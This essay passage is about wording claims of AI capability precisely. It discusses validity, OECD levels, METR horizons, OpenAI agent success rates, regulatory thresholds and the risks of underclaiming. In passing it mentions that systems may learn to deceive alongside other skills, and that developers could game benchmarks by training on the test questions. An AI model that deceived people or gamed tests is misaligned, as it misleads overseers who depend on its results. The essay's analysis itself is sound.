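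Some commenters objected that a list of capabilities suggests developers can choose which ones to build, so a listener may reasonably ask why anyone would build a system that is good at deception. But abilities often develop together. A program that learns to win at a board game may learn to feint, because feints win games, without anyone adding deception on purpose. The word "capabilities" hides this connection, which "intelligence" conveys. One commenter suggested also using phrases such as "general problem-solving ability", which make it clear that the concern is not physical strength, such as that of a robot's arm.

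"Capability" seems the better word for what one system can do at one task, because researchers can test it. In a forecast about future systems, the connection between abilities matters more, and a writer can state that connection outright. For example, researchers could check the claim that "models that plan better also deceive better", but not the claim that "models are getting more intelligent".

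### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues propose a way to check whether a test result supports a claim. Their Stanford brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), summarises it for policymakers. The method is to decide what the claim is about, state the claim explicitly, and ask whether the evidence supports it. A claim may be about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or about a construct, which they can measure only indirectly, such as mathematical reasoning.

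Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might conclude that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, or that it has reached expert-level mathematical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues consider the textbook claim reasonable because they think the two kinds of problem use similar techniques. Anyone who doubts it can test the system on 50 textbook problems. The claim about reasoning goes much further, because experts also need common sense, adaptability and awareness of their own thinking, and olympiad scores provide little evidence of these.

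Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity, a term from psychological testing for how well the evidence supports an interpretation of a score:

| Validity | General question | Question about olympiad scores and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do olympiad problems cover enough of what reasoning involves? |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an accepted standard? | Do systems with high scores also do well on tests of common-sense reasoning? |
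| Construct | Does the test measure the intended thing? | Do the problems measure all of reasoning, and only reasoning? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Can the system solve textbook problems in a different format? |
| Consequential | What are the effects of using the test? | Does the focus on olympiads lead researchers to neglect other kinds of reasoning? |

Consequential validity differs from the other four kinds because a test could distort a whole field of research and still give a correct result for one model. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone shares their view of validity. An assessor could use the other four kinds to judge whether a claim is true, and reserve consequential validity for deciding how to use the test.

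The Stanford brief applies the method to GPQA, a "PhD-level" science benchmark of 448 questions, of which experts with PhDs get only 65% right. The brief concludes that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A claim about specialised science in general would need more evidence, such as open-ended questions and other fields. A claim about general reasoning is largely unsupported. These ratings are subjective, as the brief says, and the method has no rule for how much evidence is enough.

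An unsupported claim may still be true. If a system proved important new theorems, it would be reasonable to credit it with expert-level mathematical reasoning, regardless of what olympiad scores can establish. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of discarding a test because it doesn't measure a broad ability. Olympiad scores, for example, are still good evidence of how well a system solves olympiad problems.

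### Plain levels and single scales

The OECD instead describes AI capabilities in plain words. More than 50 experts spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine human abilities, including language, problem solving, vision and manipulation. Each ability has a five-level scale that ends at full human equivalence, with a short description of what systems at each level can do "accurately and consistently".

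A minister who has never heard of GPQA can understand these descriptions. The phrase "accurately and consistently" rules out the loosest sense of "can", a single success in many tries. But it doesn't specify a success rate, so two experts could disagree about whether a system that succeeds nine times in ten has reached a given level.

The ratings also go out of date. The first version, from 2025, placed current systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The OECD team soon wrote that the ratings needed updating for 2025 systems, and planned to do this in early 2026. Others may reuse a rating long after it is outdated. An OECD paper (2026) maps the indicators to occupations to estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI. If a rating is too low, the exposure estimate will also be too low for every job that depends on that ability.

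A single number for capability can rank systems correctly without measuring how far apart they are. If one student scores 60% on a mathematics test and another scores 40%, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it makes little sense to say that student is 50% better.

More sophisticated measures have the same problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, using a version of the formula that relates success to ability and difficulty. With the steepness set to 1, a model that scores 27% on a benchmark has an ability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% has an ability two units above it. Those distances depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and a different curve might fit the scores equally well.

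METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. It estimated the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5. The data don't show whether minutes or doublings are the right way to count capability.

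AI capability is still worth measuring, even though every current scale depends on the test used. Temperature once had a similar problem, because different liquids expand differently as they warm, and physicists eventually found a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. Until someone does the same for AI, "more capable" is usually safe as a ranking, but "twice as capable" has no clear meaning unless it is tied to a specific result, such as "twice as likely to finish this task".

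### The parts of a complete claim

A claim about a particular task takes more words to state than a single number. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* separates the system from its tools and settings, the task, the metric and the baseline for comparison. Adding a date to these five parts makes six. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* describes every measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances, so the tested cases stand for a larger group.

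Here is an invented example, which could replace "the model knows organic chemistry":

> In June 2026, version 3 of the model tried to plan syntheses for 50 compounds chosen at random from a published list. It had a database of reactions and one attempt per compound. Professional chemists successfully carried out its plans for 40 of the compounds. Graduate students with the same database planned successful syntheses for 30.

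- The subject is version 3. The claim doesn't extend to version 4, or to a copy that somebody has trained further.
- The task is to plan syntheses for compounds on a known list. Random choice matters, because otherwise the testers could have picked easy compounds.
- The conditions and tools are the database, the single attempt and the professionals who carried out the plans.
- The success rate is 40 of 50. Giving both numbers lets a reader work out that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%, which "80%" alone would not.
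- The comparison group is the graduate students. Without them, a reader who isn't a chemist can't tell whether 40 is impressive.
- The date tells the reader how many newer models may have appeared since.

Even this claim describes only performance. Evaluators would need further tests, such as varying the input as the conditional analysis requires, to find out whether the successes were more than coincidence.

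A headline is too short for all of this, so it can reasonably keep the task and the success rate and leave the rest to a document that readers can find. That document is often inadequate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on a review of 52 studies of good evaluation practice, which agreed that communication and reporting are weak points.

### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes close to a complete claim. The company estimates that when its staff gave its coding agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without human intervention in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

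OpenAI also gave rates for particular kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). An average over these tasks depends on the mix. With the same agents, a laboratory whose tasks were 90% monitoring and 10% inference and serving code would have a success rate of about 74%, and one with the opposite mix would have a rate of about 30%.

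Omitting a few words can change the meaning of these figures considerably, and "without human intervention" is the easiest phrase to omit. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the success rate for those tasks with help included would be above 70%, at least double the unaided rate. The online summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, makes the reverse mistake by saying that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", when they failed to finish 75% without help. If one correction from a researcher was enough in 40% of all the tasks, the failure rate with help included was 35%.

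A success rate also depends on which tasks are counted. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents had 46 clear successes, 54 clear failures and 20 uncertain results, leaving out the uncertain ones would give a success rate of 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 55%.

The rise since March is harder to interpret than either month's figure, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, as OpenAI acknowledges. If agents completed 55% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months, increasing the share of easy tasks from 29% to 80% would raise the overall rate from 23% to 46%. The figures could also understate the improvement, because people tend to give harder work to an assistant who has done well.

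Of the six parts, OpenAI's claim is strong on task, success rate and date. It is weaker on the subject, because "agents" covers several models, and the company changed the models and the software around them during the year. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because it indicates how many hours a person would need but not how often a person would succeed.

### Four loose claims, rewritten

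The table applies the same standard to four claims. The first comes from the page title of Udinmwen's article and the second from its summary. The third is Anthropic's description of its model, which the Stanford brief quotes. The fourth is a conclusion that a careless reader might draw from the trial of beginners in a biology laboratory.

| Loose claim | Main fault | Better version |
|---|---|---|
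| AI agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help. | "Multi-hour" is too broad, and the company and date are missing. | In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. |
| AI agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. | It counts every task that needed help as a failure. | Between 1 August and 18 October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 25% of their inference and serving code tasks unaided. They may have completed others with help. |
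| Claude demonstrates graduate-level reasoning. | It moves from a test score to a construct. | On a stated date, a named version of Claude, with stated tools, answered x% of GPQA's 448 multiple-choice science questions correctly. Experts with PhDs answered 65%. |
| AI can't help beginners make a virus. | It treats an inconclusive trial as proof of no effect. | In an eight-week trial in mid-2025, 5.2% of beginners with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed three core tasks. There were too few successes to rule out a doubling. |

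The two denials need as much care as the two positive claims, because nobody can try every prompt and tool. Testers can make a denial more defensible by stating what they tried, as in "failed in all 40 attempts, with a web browser and two hours for each".

Flaws in the test may also lower a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. If broken tasks always count as failures, a perfect programmer would score about 70%, and an agent that scored 60% would have solved about 86% of the solvable tasks. Writing that this agent "can't do 40% of software tasks" would be misleading, because most of its failures would come from broken tasks.

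### Capability thresholds in rules

Loose wording does more harm when a capability triggers a duty. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying a model as having systemic risk.

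A claim that a model matches the best models includes a subject and a comparison group, but no task or success rate. The comparison group also changes as the best models improve, so a model that once matched them may fall behind without becoming less dangerous. The number of operations used in training is fixed and easy to check, but it only measures how much computation went into the model, and a developer with better methods may get a more capable model from fewer operations.

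The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are even less specific. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* that the Act uses broad terms and relies on standards organisations to turn them into measurements. This approach assumes that every requirement has a metric that captures it accurately. Roth and colleagues worry that developers will improve the metric in ways that worsen the property it is meant to measure. For example, if a standard required a score of 95% on a known set of 1,000 questions, a developer could train a model on those questions and pass without making the model any safer.

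A more precise threshold is harder to dispute but easier to game. One possible solution is to publish the task and the required success rate but keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly.

OpenAI makes safety decisions under its own Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This wording is good in that it specifies who uses the model, for what, and compared with what, so it concerns uplift rather than the model's knowledge. But it doesn't quantify "meaningful". If a trial found that AI raised beginners' success from 6% to 12%, people could disagree about whether the help was meaningful, since success doubled but 88% still failed. OpenAI would have to decide while it had a product waiting for release.

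Under the same framework's threshold for AI research, a model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The 46% figure doesn't settle whether the agents have reached this threshold, since an assistant's value depends on which tasks get done and how much checking they need. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. A team of ten that is willing to lose four people values its agents at about two thirds of a colleague for each of the six who remain. The question was hypothetical and the answers are opinions, but they are more relevant than the 46% figure because, like the threshold, they compare the agents' value to that of human colleagues.

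### When "knows" is the better word

Some claims are about information. OpenAI tests its models on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, which covers public facts about people. "The model knows the birthplaces of most of the people in the test" would report a result more clearly than an ability claim such as "the model can produce the birthplaces of public figures". That wording is fair if the model also passes tests with paraphrases and inferences.

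A knowledge claim of this kind should also cover what the model does when it lacks the answer. OpenAI reports both how often the model is right and how often it makes up an answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second invents answers. They have equal knowledge, but only the first is safe to consult without checking.

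"Knows" is also useful when the danger lies in the information itself. If a hospital's patient records got into a model's training data, the patients would want to know whether the model had retained them. Saying "it can't usually recite your record" would mislead them, because somebody could keep asking until it did. "Knows" (or Shanahan's more cautious "contains") directly conveys the worry that the information is in the model at all.

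For most other risks, someone must act before harm occurs, so the ability claim is more useful. A writer can also make both claims: "The model knows the standard methods for growing cells, but in the trial it often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA."

### The case against understatement

Careful wording can become a habit of understating what systems can do. Bowman (2022) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language technology researchers often did this, partly in reaction to hype, and that it was more dangerous than it looked.

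One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study that fooled reading-comprehension systems by adding distracting sentences to the text. The result was valuable, but researchers kept citing it as evidence about current systems long after better ones had appeared. On one version of the test, the best system in the original study scored 39 out of 100, and a model from 2019 scored 69.

Papers analysing language models often studied outdated ones. Bowman randomly sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. On a small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Someone who read only the analysis papers would have concluded that language models couldn't do a task that the best of them had nearly mastered.

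Other understatements come from the choice of test questions. Researchers sometimes build a test from examples that a particular model gets wrong. That model will score zero by design, and similar models will probably do badly too. Such a test can help engineers find weaknesses, but Bowman points out that they can learn almost nothing about a model's ability from the absolute score. A tester could even build a test on which a careful person would score zero, by choosing questions whose answers people disagree about.

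Bowman also objects to how people use philosophical arguments. A well-known 2020 paper argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if "meaning" is the relation between language and the outside world. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition. But it doesn't imply anything about how well such a system will translate a contract, and later papers cited it as if it did.

Bowman argues that understating what AI can do backfires, even when the aim is to discourage careless use. A company that uses software to screen job applications can see that the software works for its purposes. If researchers say the software understands nothing, the company will have less reason to believe them when they say, correctly, that the software is biased. Understatement also makes it harder to prepare for stronger systems, since governments won't plan for abilities that experts deny.

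One respondent to the paper agreed that the mistakes occur but doubted that they came from a wish to fight hype. Researchers who propose a new method have an ordinary reason to stress the failures of the old ones. If this is right, appeals to caution about hype won't help much, and reviewers would do better to ask which model a negative result came from.

Bowman's concern looks stronger now than it did in 2022. Bowman expected upheavals in medicine, law and education over "many years or decades", but progress has been much faster. OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success rate on one class of research tasks in seven months, even if a change in the tasks explains part of the rise. If criticism lags three years behind the models, a claim about what AI can't do would now describe systems from 2023.

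None of this makes hype acceptable, as Bowman also says. An exaggerated report about a rival's weapon can start an arms race, and a dismissive one can leave a country without safeguards. But while systems are improving, a correct claim that AI can't do something tends to become false, often without anyone withdrawing it, whereas an exaggerated claim may come true. A writer who reports that a system failed should therefore name the model and the date, and try the newest model available before writing "AI can't".
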